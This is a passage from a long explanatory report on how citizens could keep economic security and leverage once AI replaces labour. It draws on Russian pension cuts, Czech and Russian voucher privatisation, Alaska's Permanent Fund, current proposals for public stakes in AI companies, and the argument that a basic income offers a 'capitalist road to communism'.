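The government was about to lose, and it wins by cutting pensions. Some of the Russian figures fit. Pension spending fell from 6.9 percent of GDP in 1992 to 4.5 percent in 1996. In early 1993 managers' households had 1.8 times the income per head of pensioners' households, and by late 1996 almost 2.5 times. In surveys after the 1996 presidential election, 93 percent of entrepreneurs said they had chosen Yeltsin over his communist opponent, compared with 52 percent of pensioners. (The surveys exaggerated Yeltsin's lead.)

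These figures do not prove that Yeltsin's government planned it this way. The model also puts managers and workers in one camp, which is hard to defend. Richter (2006), in *Wage arrears and economic voting in Russia*, reports that about half of all workers were owed wages at the time of the election, so these workers were hardly gaining at the pensioners' expense.

Kapstein and Milanovic's explanation is more convincing on how well each group was organised. Russian managers had money, access to officials and a clear common interest, and the new business class paid for much of Yeltsin's campaign. Pensioners were numerous but had no lobby, and many lived in remote villages. In Poland, pensioners made up a similar share of voters, but their incomes rose relative to workers' incomes. Kapstein and Milanovic think this was partly because Poland had strong unions and farmers' groups, which could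 resist the managers.

The Polish unions owed much of their strength to strikes against a communist state. In August 1980 strikers at the Gdańsk shipyard and elsewhere forced the government to accept an independent trade union, Solidarity. The government suppressed it under martial law the next year, but Solidarity survived underground and won the elections of 1989. The state employed nearly all the strikers. As sole employer, it could easily deprive one disobedient worker of a living, but it could not dismiss all the strikers because it needed ships and coal.

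### If nobody needs people's work

Rudolf Laine, who writes the blog No Set Gauge, argues that labour-replacing AI would take away people's power over the state. Laine thinks states have treated people better since the Industrial Revolution partly because states needed them. A country that wanted to be rich and well armed needed educated workers and gained from letting them think and trade freely. Workers could also strike, and soldiers could refuse orders. If machines do the work and the fighting, a government gains more by spending on machines than on people, and a UBI would depend on the government's goodwill.

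The communist record supports only part of this. Stalin's government badly needed workers and educated them, as Laine would expect, but it also treated them brutally and made quitting a job a crime. Being needed helped Polish workers in 1980 because they could strike together. A government that needs people may invest in them or coerce them, depending on how well they can resist.

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to Laine, accepts that cheap AI labour would remove a major reason for governments to serve their citizens, but suggests that existing democracies might well continue for a time. Voters might even become keener to tax wealth, since economic growth would no longer depend on rich entrepreneurs.

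A wealth tax could reduce the importance of fortunes without confiscating them. Suppose the economy grows by 20 percent a year and a fortune earns 25 percent. A yearly tax of 10 percent of the fortune cuts its growth to 15 percent. Even if the owner reinvests everything, the fortune's size relative to the economy halves in about 16 years. This works only if the government can still collect the tax. Astral Codex Ten suggests asking AI companies to build models that obey the US government over the company if the two conflict. That would help a democratic government enforce its laws, but it would also give a bad government an obedient workforce.

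### Control over the machines

Trammell and Ho take up the same worry when they rank schemes by how much control each gives citizens. With a UBI, citizens influence the machines only as voters, through the politicians who tax and regulate companies. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state is also a shareholder, so it can vote on how a company is run and still receives dividends if the company moves abroad. Under UBC, citizens hold the shares themselves, so they can vote and collect dividends without going through the state.

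Trammell and Ho also consider giving citizens control over physical equipment. Each person would own some valuable machines, with a switch to direct them, shut them down or even destroy them. People could then stop production as strikers do today. Trammell and Ho use the idea to show how far citizens' control could go, and concede that it might sound cartoonish and that a badly designed version would be very dangerous.

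The ranking is approximate. A million people with a few shares each may never agree on how to vote, while a democratic fund could use its large stake to change a company's policy. If people want control, they could also buy shares with their UBI. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might hand out capital anyway: people may save too little or invest badly, widely spread ownership may protect everyone from a powerful few, and a large fund may invest more cheaply than individuals can.

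They also think the pessimistic argument may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour the market does not value highly, including the destitute, the disabled and above all the old. No law of nature requires this to end. Today, other taxpayers fund the legal system that a rich tax evader faces, and they keep paying partly because it would punish them too. This arrangement could keep supporting people who produce nothing as long as the wealthy expect one another to comply.

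That is a serious objection to Laine, because it rests on what rich democracies have done for decades. But most taxpayers expect to grow old, and any of them could become disabled, so they are partly paying for their own protection, whereas the owner of a thousand robots may see little chance of ever needing a UBI. Pensioners also have working children who vote and can strike. Trammell and Ho understand why people would want a firmer guarantee. They point out that, by the same reasoning, robot owners could support everyone through voluntary gifts they expected of one another, and nobody they know of proposes to rely on that.

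Oil states offer a rough test, because their revenue depends little on their citizens' work. Kuwait has provided its citizens with generous benefits for decades, as Trammell and Ho would expect. In 2014 it stripped several opposition figures of their citizenship, and with it their right to those benefits. Most people kept their benefits, but the state could take them away from its critics.

### Which protection fits which danger

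State ownership made the state almost the only employer, so a dismissed worker had nowhere else to go. Under one-party rule, the worker also could not appeal to an independent court, campaign against the government or safely accept help. Stalin's victims faced both conditions. By 1996 private firms were spreading and Russia held contested elections, so the pensioners of that year faced neither, but they depended on a treasury that did not collect its taxes.

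The most direct protection against political punishment is a legal right to the payment that independent courts enforce. The law could list the few grounds for stopping it, such as death or emigration, and require the state to keep paying while a person appeals. A conditional scheme is harder to protect this way, because an official can always question whether a critic has met the conditions. Courts are much less useful when the state has run out of money, because a ruling that it owes a pension does not raise the tax revenue needed to pay it.

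Elections let people remove a government that abuses its power over incomes. The Russian case suggests that recipients also need organisations that can act between elections, as unions did for Polish pensioners. If unions disappear along with jobs, people who live on a UBI may need their own independently funded associations.

Indexation protects against a slower loss, in which the state keeps making payments but lets them fall behind wages. Kapstein and Milanovic report that Soviet pensions did not change between 1932 and 1956, while wages rose tenfold. From 1956 to 1981 the minimum wage rose by 160 percent and the minimum pension by 67 percent, so the pension lost over a third of its value relative to the wage. In a post-labour economy, wages would be a poor guide for setting payments, so the law would have to tie them to something else, such as national output.

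The most natural answer to Trotsky would be to have several payers, since someone cut off by one could live on the others. This works only if the payers decide separately. From the late 1940s, the big Hollywood studios agreed not to hire suspected communists, so a screenwriter rejected by one on those grounds could not turn to another. Payers can also fail together. Russian workers had thousands of employers in 1996, yet about half of the workers were owed wages. Richter (2006) found that old men in households with unpaid wages were almost twice as likely to die before the next survey. A national fund and a regional fund would give people real security only if they did not both depend on the same tax or the same AI company.

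Private holdings give people income that no official has to approve each month. When a state payment is late, people can live on that income or sell some of what they own. But a state that controls the courts can seize shares, as Stalin's government seized peasants' land and livestock. It could also freeze everyone's shares at once if one ministry kept the only register of owners.

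## What happened when citizens were given shares in state property?

In the early 1990s the Czechoslovak and Russian governments offered citizens shares in much of the state's industry, almost for free. Within a few years managers, investment funds and a small number of financiers controlled most of it, and few citizens drew a lasting income from it. Alaska, by contrast, kept the capital from its oil money in one public fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, although politicians have recently reduced the payment. Today's plans for sharing the wealth from AI borrow from both approaches.

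### Dividends, property and coupons

In Lange's version of market socialism, the state would decide how much of the public firms' profit to reinvest and pay out the rest as a social dividend. Lange accepted almost any rule for dividing the money, such as equal sums or sums based on age and family size, provided it did not influence which jobs people chose. If miners earn 100 and clerks 80, an equal dividend of 50 keeps the gap at 20, but a dividend of half of each worker's wage widens it to 30 and draws too many people into mining.

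In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), the British economist James Meade considered what automation would do to a country in which few people owned the machines. He feared that wages would fall and many people would end up as servants of the very rich. He thought forcing wages up would reduce employment and very high taxes on the rich would discourage work and saving, so he also considered two other forms of ownership. In what he called a property-owning democracy, capital stays private, but taxes on large gifts and inheritances help to spread it widely. In a socialist state, the government owns the capital and pays out the profits as a social dividend.

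If profits are shared equally, citizens receive the same income whether they own the shares themselves or the state owns them and pays a social dividend. People who own their shares can sell them in an emergency and depend less on the government's goodwill, but they can also lose them. People who live on a social dividend cannot gamble away the capital, but the government can cut the payment. Meade wanted a mixture of the two. In *Agathotopia* (1989), he proposed that the state own about half the country's capital and leave the companies under private management. He called this "topsy-turvy nationalisation" because Britain's postwar governments had done the reverse. They had taken over the management of whole industries, but much of the profit went to paying interest on the compensation owed to the former owners.

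After the Soviet collapse, the American economist John Roemer tried to rescue market socialism. In *A Future for Socialism* (1994), he proposed giving every adult an equal number of coupons to buy shares in mutual funds, which would use the coupons to buy shares in companies. Citizens would collect dividends for life, and their shares would return to the state when they died. They could switch funds but could not exchange their coupons or shares for money, so the rich could not buy up the shares of the poor.

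Roemer also thought equal ownership would change what voters wanted from companies. Suppose a factory in a town of 100 people could earn 200 more a year by removing its filters, and the smoke would cost each resident 3. If everyone owns an equal share, each person gains 2 and loses 3, so they all want the filters. Someone who owned half the factory would gain 100, lose 3 and have good reason to lobby against the filters. The scheme's weak point is investment, because companies cannot build anything with coupons. They would borrow from banks, many of them public, and a soft budget constraint could return.

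### Two proposals to Gorbachev

By the time Roemer wrote, it was almost too late to try his idea. In 1990 the Soviet state still owned nearly everything, and Western economists sent it proposals for sharing out this property.

Thirty economists, most of them American, urged Mikhail Gorbachev on 7 November 1990 to let people run private businesses but keep the rent of land public. *An Open Letter to Mikhail Gorbachev* (Tideman, Vickrey, Gaffney and colleagues, 1990) proposed that everyone who used land should pay its current rental value each year. Users could keep the land as long as they paid, and could sell the buildings on it. The part of the rent that came from nature would belong equally to all citizens, while the part that came from roads, parks and other services would go to the governments that provided them. The signatories included the Nobel laureates James Tobin, Franco Modigliani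 and Robert Solow. Nicolaus Tideman had organised a conference on the subject in New York that August, and Gray (1991) reports that Soviet specialists on rent attended.

The letter gives six reasons not to sell the land outright, and several apply equally to factories. If the state sold so much at once, prices would collapse. Many people who could use land well had no money or credit to buy it. Buyers would also offer little because they did not trust the political future. Suppose a plot earns 10 a year. A buyer content with a 5 percent return would pay 200 for it, but one who feared that a later government might seize it could demand 25 percent and pay only 40. The state would then give up 10 a year for a single payment of 40, and speculators who resold the plot in calmer times would collect the difference.

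Edgar Feige, an economist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed giving citizens shares in state enterprises. His *Perestroika And Socialist Privatization* (1990) asked whether a country could, for the first time in history, build capitalism on an equal distribution of wealth. His plan would have turned some 46,000 state enterprises into companies with tradable shares. Feige's *Perestroika and Ruble Convertibility* explains that half of the "citizen shares" would be divided equally among all citizens. The government would keep other shares and fund itself partly from their dividends instead of taxes. Workers, managers and foreign investors would get smaller stakes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Transition to a Market Economy* describes similar plans by Wolfgang Ullmann in East Germany and the Soviet lawyer Vladik Nersesyants.

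Gorbachev adopted neither proposal. In *Socialist Privatization*, a reply to critics, Feige (1990) estimated that his citizen shares would have been a substantial safety net during the reforms. He thought the real difficulty was that the government had not told people what the shares were worth, and that people probably would not have believed it anyway. Russians had the same trouble judging the value of their vouchers two years later.

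### How a voucher became a share

Voucher privatisation transfers state firms to citizens through certificates exchangeable for shares. The Czechoslovak government began by asking the managers of each firm for a privatisation plan. Anyone else, including foreigners, could submit a rival plan, so managers who refused to cooperate risked being bound by someone else's. Mládek (1995), in *Privatizing the Czech Republic*, considers this competition an important safeguard.

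The state then sold a book of coupons to every adult who wanted one, for about 1,000 crowns ($35). The coupons carried points that people could use to bid for shares or hand to an investment fund to bid on their behalf. They could not legally sell the points. The Moscow Times' *Share Program Ends* reports that by the end of the Czech programme, six million people had become shareholders in 1,849 companies, which made up nearly a third of the country's industry.

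The auction took place in rounds, and officials changed the prices between them. In this invented example, a company has 1,000 shares for sale.

| Round | Price in points | Shares requested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 2,400 | Far too many requests, so nobody gets shares and the price rises |
| 2 | 75 | 900 | All 900 requests succeed, and the price falls for the last 100 shares |
| 3 | 65 | 105 | Slightly too many requests, so each bidder gets a little less |

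This was close to the trial and error that Lange had proposed for copper and steel, except that officials were pricing the factories themselves, and only until they had private owners. (The comparison with Lange is this report's own.)

Russia's programme, which started in October 1992, was simpler. Every citizen, including children, could collect a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles for a fee of around 50 US cents. Bidders at an auction usually handed in their vouchers and divided the shares. If 40 vouchers came in for 1,000 shares, each voucher bought 25 shares, and if 4,000 came in, each bought a quarter of a share. These bidders all received something without having to guess a price, but the number of shares a voucher bought depended on how many other vouchers were handed in.

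*Russia and the Post-Soviet Rent Opportunity*, citing a report by the American broadcaster NPR, says that roughly 15,000 enterprises had been privatised this way by 1994. Employees had first claim on their company's shares, and outsiders such as pensioners and teachers could bid only for what was left. According to Mládek, employees could buy up to 40 percent of the shares, and in some cases 51 percent, while voucher auctions covered another 20 to 25 percent.

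### Where the vouchers went

Most Czechs knew little about the companies on offer, so many let a fund choose for them. Funds collected about 70 percent of the points in the first wave. The most famous were the Harvard funds of Viktor Kožený, who had studied at Harvard University but had no other connection with it. In early 1992 his advertisements promised people ten times their fee after a year and a day. More than 800,000 people signed up, and other funds made their own promises.

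Suppose a Czech nurse pays 1,035 crowns, including the registration stamp, and signs all her points over to Kožený. She receives shares in a Harvard fund, which owns shares in factories and banks, and never chooses a company herself. Because her fee is tiny compared with the assets behind it, she can sell early at a low price and still make a profit. If she keeps the shares for long-term income, she is likely to be disappointed. In the mid-1990s Kožený's group merged the funds into a holding company, and much of its wealth ended up abroad, beyond the shareholders' reach. In 2010 a Prague court convicted Kožený in his absence of defrauding them. He was living in the Bahamas by then, and shareholders waited many years for whatever a liquidator could recover.

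Russians could sell their vouchers for cash immediately. The price of a voucher fell to about 4,000 roubles within two months, and shop prices were rising fast, so a family short of food had good reason to sell. Others gave their vouchers to funds that later vanished, or used them to buy shares that paid little or nothing. Supyan, in *Privatization in Russia*, writes of "mass disappointment" among people who had expected real ownership, dividends and a better standard of living. Three of the programme's advisers calculated in *Privatizing Russia* (1995) that voucher prices put the value of all Russian industry at less than $12 billion, about as much as one large American food company.

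### How insiders and funds gained control

Those advisers, Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, also explained their choices in *Voucher privatization* (1994), written while the programme was still under way. It reports that around 80 percent of a typical company's shares went to the public, with 50 percent going to the company's own workers and managers and 30 percent to outsiders. Early surveys found that managers held an average of only 13 percent. But managers knew what the company was worth, and workers who depended on the director for their flats were unlikely to vote against him.

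Outsiders sometimes challenged managers. A Harvard Business School graduate bought 6 percent of the Vladimir Tractor Works and tried to remove its chief executive. He failed, but got a seat on the board. At a furniture factory in Moscow, funds joined forces with the deputy manager, threw out the manager, moved production to the outskirts and sold the valuable land for an office building. Around Vladivostok, managers persuaded the local government to stop privatisation for a while. The biggest Russian fortunes came more from what happened later, in 1995, when the government handed stakes in some of the most valuable oil and metal companies to a few bankers as security for loans it did not repay.

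Czech owners faced a different problem, which Czechs called "tunnelling": the people who controlled a company moved its assets out for their own benefit. Suppose a fund manager controls a factory but owns only 30 percent of it. He makes the factory sell its output to his own trading firm for 10 less than the market price. The trading firm gains 10, his stake in the factory loses 3, and he is 7 better off. The other shareholders lose 7. They still own the same number of shares, but the shares pay less. The Czech government did not set up a securities commission to police the market until 1998, five years after the first wave ended.

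Mládek partly foresaw this in 1995, when he wrote that most Czech companies would need a "second privatization" to bring the shares into the hands of active owners, possibly at small shareholders' expense. He still counted the programme as a success, because it had won mass support for reform in a very hard period. He also noticed that private ownership had protected people who were out of favour. Some communist officials who lost their posts after 1989 could not find new ones until private firms appeared and they could join or start one, an option that dissidents under the old system did not have.

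### Was there any alternative?

Boycko and colleagues accept that selling firms to the highest bidder is usually more efficient, but argue that it was politically impossible in Eastern Europe. Ordinary people in Poland and Czechoslovakia had enough money to buy only 1 to 10 percent of the assets at their official value. Those who did have money were mostly black marketeers, former communist officials and foreigners, and voters would not accept a sale to them. Russia also had more than 25,000 firms to privatise. Preparing and selling a few a month would have taken a century, and managers were already stealing what they could.

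Vouchers, by contrast, were popular, and a song about privatisation reached number five in the Russian charts. Vouchers also made the programme harder to stop. When a less reform-minded cabinet took office in January 1993, it could not end the programme without making millions of vouchers worthless. The favours to insiders were also meant to protect the programme, since managers could have blocked it if they had gained nothing from it.

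Slovakia does not fit this argument well. By July 1995, 3.5 million Slovaks had registered for a second wave of vouchers, a million more than for the first, but Vladimír Mečiar's government cancelled it and offered them five-year bonds instead. Slovakia used booklets of points, which Boycko and colleagues had predicted a government would find easier to cancel than vouchers with a sum of money printed on them. Even so, a promise of shares protects people much less than shares they already hold do.

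The advisers were defending their own work in a paper they finished in 1993, before anyone could measure the results. Their political argument is plausible, and we cannot know what would have happened if Russia had sold its firms slowly. But giving insiders large stakes, the concession that got the programme approved, also left many companies under their old managers.

Later studies found that the type of new owner affected how much a firm changed. Simeon Djankov and Peter Murrell reviewed more than 100 studies in 2002 and found about 50 percent more restructuring in firms that went to outsiders than in firms that went to insiders. Funds, foreigners and other large owners brought about more than ten times as much change as scattered individual shareholders, who achieved very little. In 2006 David Brown, John Earle and Álmos Telegdy published a comparison of manufacturing firms in four countries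 before and after privatisation.

| Country | Effect of privatisation on productivity |
|---|---|
| Romania | +15% |
| Hungary | +8% |
| Ukraine | +2% |
| Russia | −3% |

Sales to foreign owners raised productivity by 18 to 35 percent. Hungary had mostly sold its firms, while Russia and Ukraine had given large stakes to insiders, though the countries also differed in their courts, banks and politics. These studies measure how well the firms did, but a citizen could own part of a much-improved factory and still receive nothing if whoever controlled it kept the gains.

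### Alaska's dividend

Alaska pays its residents a dividend from its Permanent Fund but has never given them shares. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and similar income into the fund, whose capital the legislature cannot spend. Professional managers invest it around the world. Everyone who meets the residency rules, including children, receives the dividend each October. Kaznacheev (2026), in *From Oil Wells to Citizens’ Wealth*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, reports that the fund grew from $734,000 in 1977 to more than $80 billion, and that the dividend keeps 2 to 3 percent of Alaskans out of poverty. He cites research that found no fall in overall employment and slightly more part-time work.

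Alaskans can spend the dividend but cannot sell the right to future ones. Someone who needs money badly in one year still gets the payment the next, which was not true of a Russian who sold a voucher. Newborn children and new residents join, and people who leave drop out. This makes Alaska the nearest thing to Lange's social dividend in operation, although most of its economy is private. (Kaznacheev does not mention Lange.)

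The weak point is the dividend, which the constitution does not protect. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for it, and the following year Alaska's supreme court ruled that the legislature must approve the payment annually like any other spending. Since 2018 the state has drawn about 5 percent of the fund's average value each year and divided it between the budget and the dividend. For a fund of $80 billion, that is about $4 billion a year, or some $5,400 for each of roughly 740,000 residents. In 2025 they received around $1,000, the smallest dividend yet after adjusting for inflation. Lawmakers have reduced the dividend repeatedly, despite the local view, which Kaznacheev repeats, that doing so is political suicide. The rest of the money pays for public services, so residents still benefit from it, but they no longer decide how to spend it.

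### Plans for a share in AI

Nicolas Berggruen and Nathan Gardels of the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, have argued for universal basic capital (UBC) for years. They want every citizen to have an individual account in a large investment fund. They start from Thomas Piketty's observation that inequality grows when the return on capital exceeds the economy's growth rate. In their view, a universal basic income leaves that process alone and only corrects the result each year. In *Universal Basic Capital*, they count the new "Trump Accounts" as an early form of UBC. The US government puts $1,000 into an account for an eligible child, invests it in the stock market and locks it until the child is 18. Families can add up to $5,000 a year.

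At a return of 7 percent, $1,000 grows to about $3,400 in 18 years, or to about $173,000 if the family adds $5,000 at the end of every year. Berggruen and Gardels cite a survey in which half of Americans had less than $500 in savings, so most children would end up near the lower figure. To address this, they suggest that technology companies provide more of the starting money, for example through a tax on income from users' data. One version for California would have raised $434 million a year, about $11 per resident.

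Over several years, Sam Altman has shifted from supporting cash payments towards supporting shared ownership. He helped fund the OpenResearch cash trial, but in 2021 he was already proposing that large companies pay a yearly tax in shares to a fund owned by all Americans. Later he suggested "universal basic compute", under which everyone would get a share of a powerful AI's capacity to use, sell or donate. In April 2026 his company, OpenAI, published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, which describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". It proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and other firms that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. The Decoder points out that the proposal does not specify where the money would come from.

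In July, the Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported early talks about a gift of shares. Senator Sanders wants a 50 percent stake in every AI company with annual sales above $200 million, and Fortune (2026) reports that he expects the resulting fund to pay each American $1,000 a year. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a survey in which more than two thirds of respondents supported a transfer on that scale.

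The sums are easy to check against a population of about 340 million.

| Fund | Capital per person | Yearly payment at a 5% return |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at $850 billion | $125 | $6 |
| 5% of all the companies in Sanders's plan | $2,100 | $100 |
| 50% of the same companies, worth $7 trillion | $20,600 | $1,030 |
| Alaska's fund | $108,000 | $5,400 |

The $850 billion valuation of OpenAI comes from *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). None of these funds would let people stop working. A yearly income of $20,000 at the same return would require a fund of $400,000 per person, or $136 trillion for the whole country, almost twenty times Sanders's fund. AI companies would have to become far more valuable, and pay dividends, before the public could live on the income from owning half of them. Zuckerman notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have struggled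 to make a profit. If the companies paid out only 1 percent of their value, Sanders's $1,000 would fall to about $200.

### Why an AI company is not a Soviet factory

The Russian state owned its factories, so giving them away took nothing from private investors. Many of the factories were overstaffed and made goods few people wanted, and reformers needed owners who would force changes. Leading AI companies, by contrast, already have private owners, capable managers and fast-growing sales, and nobody proposes sharing them out to make them more efficient. For these companies, the questions are whether the public would actually receive the income and whether taking the shares would discourage investment.

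Suppose an investor can put 100 into a new AI company and expects 130 back. If the state will take half the shares for nothing once the company succeeds, the investor expects only 65 back and doesn't invest. If the state takes half the shares but also pays half the cost, the investor puts in 50 and expects 65, the same 30% return as before. A single levy on existing companies would not undo past investments, but investors might well expect another.

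Kaznacheev's more basic objection is that Alaska claims a share of oil, which no company made, while AI gets its value mainly from private investment and invention. Supporters of a public stake reply that companies trained their models on what millions of people had written, drawn and recorded. Both points have some merit. The training data justify a claim to part of the profits, but we cannot work out from the data whether that part should be 5 percent or 50. Alaska could settle its share more easily because companies bid for the right to drill.

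### Designing the shares

The voucher programmes suggest that a ban on selling has to cover the asset people end up with. Czechs could not sell their coupons, but they could sell the shares they got for them a few months later, so the ban achieved little. A Trump Account restricts access for longer but has the same problem, because the holder can withdraw everything at 18. Roemer's coupons and Alaska's dividend avoid this problem. Growiec and colleagues also recommend barring citizens from transferring their holdings.

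Boycko and colleagues defended letting people sell. They argued that poor people may need cash more than shares, and that if the law forbids sales, they will sell on the black market for even less. A regular payment meets much of this objection. In Russia, one hasty decision could use up everything a person had been given, but someone who sells this month's slice of universal basic compute will have another next month, provided the law does not let people sign away future slices.

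People also had to make that decision when nobody knew what the assets were worth. OpenAI is not listed on a stock exchange, and Garfinkle (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* that it will not be this year. If the government handed out tradable OpenAI shares now, people would have to guess their value, much as Russians did, and professional investors would guess better. A fund could accept the shares now and hold them. Acting early also has an advantage. Alaskans created their fund a year before oil began to flow through the new pipeline, when few people yet lived off the money and could object.

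A pooled fund avoids hasty sales but concentrates power. Romania put shares into five central funds, and Mládek reports that by 1995 these had become branches of government ministries. Russian reformers rejected the Polish plan for a few large funds under foreign managers, partly because they feared the funds would lobby for subsidies to their own companies. Zuckerman similarly worries that a government that depended on AI dividends might protect AI companies from regulation and competition. Futurism adds that people's security would rise and fall with the technology industry. A fund that owned shares in every part of the economy would reduce both dangers, and OpenAI's proposal includes firms outside the AI industry.

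Sanders wants the public to have control as well as income. A seven-member commission, chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would hold half of the voting shares in each company, and Tom's Hardware reports that it could block decisions it considered harmful. According to the Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy*, the commission would have sweeping influence over the AI industry and the wider American economy. Under Meade's version, the public would take half the profits and private managers would make the decisions. That would protect the companies from political orders, but the public, like the Czech nurse, would have to trust someone else to run its property honestly.

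A small or silent shareholder needs protection from tunnelling, and AI companies offer many opportunities for it. A technology group that owns both an AI laboratory and the data centres the laboratory rents could overcharge the laboratory for computing, which would shift its profit to the data centres. A public fund with half of the laboratory's shares would then receive very little. The fund could avoid this by holding shares in the parent company, or by having the right to inspect contracts between related firms and challenge them in court. Without those rights, the income from a 5 percent stake would depend on the goodwill of the people who gave it.

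## Is a basic income another road to the goal communism set itself?

A generous basic income could move a market economy towards Marx's hope of a society in which people do not have to work to live. It would do much less to help people find fulfilment in their work, which he also hoped for. Whether a country could afford it depends on how fast productivity grows and whether owners keep investing when taxes are very high.

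### Skipping socialism

Communist governments took over the factories first and put off distribution by need. The Dutch political theorist Robert van der Veen and the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs thought a country could skip the takeover. *A Capitalist Road to Communism* (1986) proposes that the country keep private firms and markets, tax incomes, and pay everyone an unconditional "universal grant", now called a UBI. As productivity grew, the government would raise the grant's share of income until what anyone earned mattered very little.

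The plan relies on its definitions of socialism and communism, which Wright quotes in *Basic Income as a Socialist Project*. Under socialism, workers own the means of production together and divide the product according to labour. Under communism, everyone can meet their basic needs, and each person's share is "entirely independent of his or her (freely provided) labor contribution". This definition does not specify who owns the factories, so a capitalist country could in principle satisfy it.

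Marx expected communism to have no private owners, markets, money or wage labour. Kandiyali, in *Marx, Communism, and Basic Income*, cites Alec Nove, a specialist on the Soviet Union, for this description and accepts that UBI is plainly inconsistent with it. But he thinks it more useful to ask whether UBI would bring people closer to what Marx valued about communism.

Van Parijs wrote the first draft in May 1983 and discussed it that September with the September Group, a circle of scholars who were rethinking Marxism. The draft combined his new argument for a basic income with a model van der Veen was developing of how a socialist country could reach full communism. *From contribution to needs* (van der Veen, 1984) describes four changes that happen together in that model: people work shorter hours, have more to consume, do more interesting work, and receive a larger share of their income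 as free grants rather than pay. In the end nobody can tell paid work from free activity. Even then people would have to choose how to spend their time, because time stays limited however abundant goods become.

The ratio of free grants to pay can also be used to measure Soviet ambitions, although van der Veen did not use it that way. Khrushchev's target was for about half of people's income to be independent of their work by 1980, which on this scale would have put the Soviet Union halfway to communism. But his plan kept the duty to work, whereas the 1986 plan would let people choose not to work.

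### What a grant does to wages

The grant was also supposed to change which jobs existed. *Curious Utopias* (Frase 2013) quotes van der Veen and Van Parijs, who predict that pay would rise for unpleasant work, because nobody would have to accept it any more, and fall for enjoyable work, because people could afford to do it for less. Employers would then have more reason to automate unpleasant jobs or make them more pleasant.

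Suppose, leaving taxes aside, that an office cleaner costs 20,000 a year and a cleaning robot that does the same work costs 26,000. The employer hires the cleaner. Once everyone has a grant of 12,000, the employer has to offer 28,000 to fill the job, so the robot is cheaper. A music teacher who used to need 25,000 can now accept 13,000 and be just as well off.

In an invited comment on the essay, the political theorist Joseph Carens questioned whether unpleasant work would become better paid. That depends partly on how many people would be content with the grant. If most cleaners want much more than the basics, they will still need the job and cannot hold out for higher pay. A heavy tax on wages also makes a pay rise worth less to them. At a 58 percent tax rate, the cleaner would keep 3,360 of the extra 8,000.

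The grant makes the music teacher cheaper to hire, so it gives employers no special reason to replace the teacher. But employers automate whatever saves them money, whether or not people enjoy the work, so a very cheap AI tutor could still take the teacher's pupils. The teacher could keep giving lessons for pleasure if anyone wanted them.

Frase imagines a basic income eventually leading to a society where machines do all the unpleasant work, people do the pleasant work unpaid, and fewer and fewer of the things they need have a price. A basic income tied to gross domestic product (GDP) would then shrink, but nobody would be poorer, because living would cost less. That reasoning works for songs and software, but not for a flat in a crowded city, because its owner can still charge rent. A tenant whose basic income fell faster than the rent would be worse off.

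Frase admires the essay as a utopia but says it leaves out the political fight that would follow if owners began to lose their profits and power, as well as ecological limits to abundance. He adds that "voluntary" work has often meant unpaid work imposed on women.

### How high can the grant go?

A simple formula, invented for this example, shows why the plan needs rising productivity. Suppose a country taxes all income at rate *t* and shares the revenue equally. People work and invest less as the tax rises, so income per head is 100(1 − *t*²). The grant is the tax rate times income:

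grant = 100(*t* − *t*³)

The tax rate is also the grant's share of income, because the government pays out everything it collects.

| Tax rate | Income per head | Grant | Grant after productivity doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 91 | 27.3 | 54.6 |
| 58% | 66.4 | 38.5 | 77.0 |
| 80% | 36 | 28.8 | 57.6 |
| 90% | 19 | 17.1 | 34.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The grant is highest where a slightly higher tax rate neither raises nor lowers revenue. This happens when 1 − 3*t*² is zero, so *t* is about 0.58. Above that rate, the total shrinks proportionally faster than the government's share of it grows, so the grant falls.

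If basic needs cost 35, the grant can cover them at first only if the tax rate is no higher than about 71 percent. Once productivity doubles, which takes 35 years at 2 percent growth a year, the rate can rise to almost 90 percent. For the grant to cover basic needs at a tax rate of 99 percent, productivity would have to be about 18 times its original level, which would take some 145 years at the same growth rate.

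People living only on the grant might not want a tax rate as high as 80 percent. After productivity doubles, they would get 57.6 at that rate, a quarter less than the 77 they would get at 58 percent. Income per head would be 72 instead of 133. In return, people would do less paid work, and the gap between those with jobs and those without would be smaller. A voter who cared most about the living standards of the poorest would choose 58 percent.

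Van Parijs later recommended something close to that. According to *Justifying Basic Income* (1996), he thought the payment should be the highest amount a society could sustain, and drew on his earlier work with van der Veen on the Laffer curve, which relates tax rates to revenue. Under this rule, the best tax rate in the formula is 58 percent however productive the country becomes. The grant would grow with the economy but remain the same share of income, so the country would get richer without coming closer to communism as he and van der Veen had defined it.

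Its share could rise without making the poorest worse off if people became more willing to work without pay. In the formula, income falls to zero at a tax rate of 100 percent because nobody works without pay. Suppose instead that half of all output comes from work people would do unpaid, so that income is 100(1 − *t*²/2). The grant then peaks at 54.4, at a tax rate of 82 percent, and a country that taxed away all earnings could still pay everyone 50. The 1986 argument therefore depends on work becoming more pleasant as well as more productive.

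*Universal basic income in a financial equilibrium* (2026) examines the same extreme, in which the state redistributes all earnings. In its model, people work and produce more than they would under pure capitalism only if a number for social sentiment is greater than 1. This number affects how people, when deciding how much to work, see the earnings they give up. Nobody has measured it for a whole country. Social pressure in the kibbutzim may have had a similar effect, but those were small communities.

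### Would owners keep investing?

The American sociologist Erik Olin Wright shared van der Veen and Van Parijs's goal but thought a capitalist country could not reach it. In his 1986 paper *Why something like socialism is necessary for the transition*, he argued that owners would move their capital abroad as soon as the government introduced such a grant. Even if the government stopped them, they could refuse to invest at home until it gave way.

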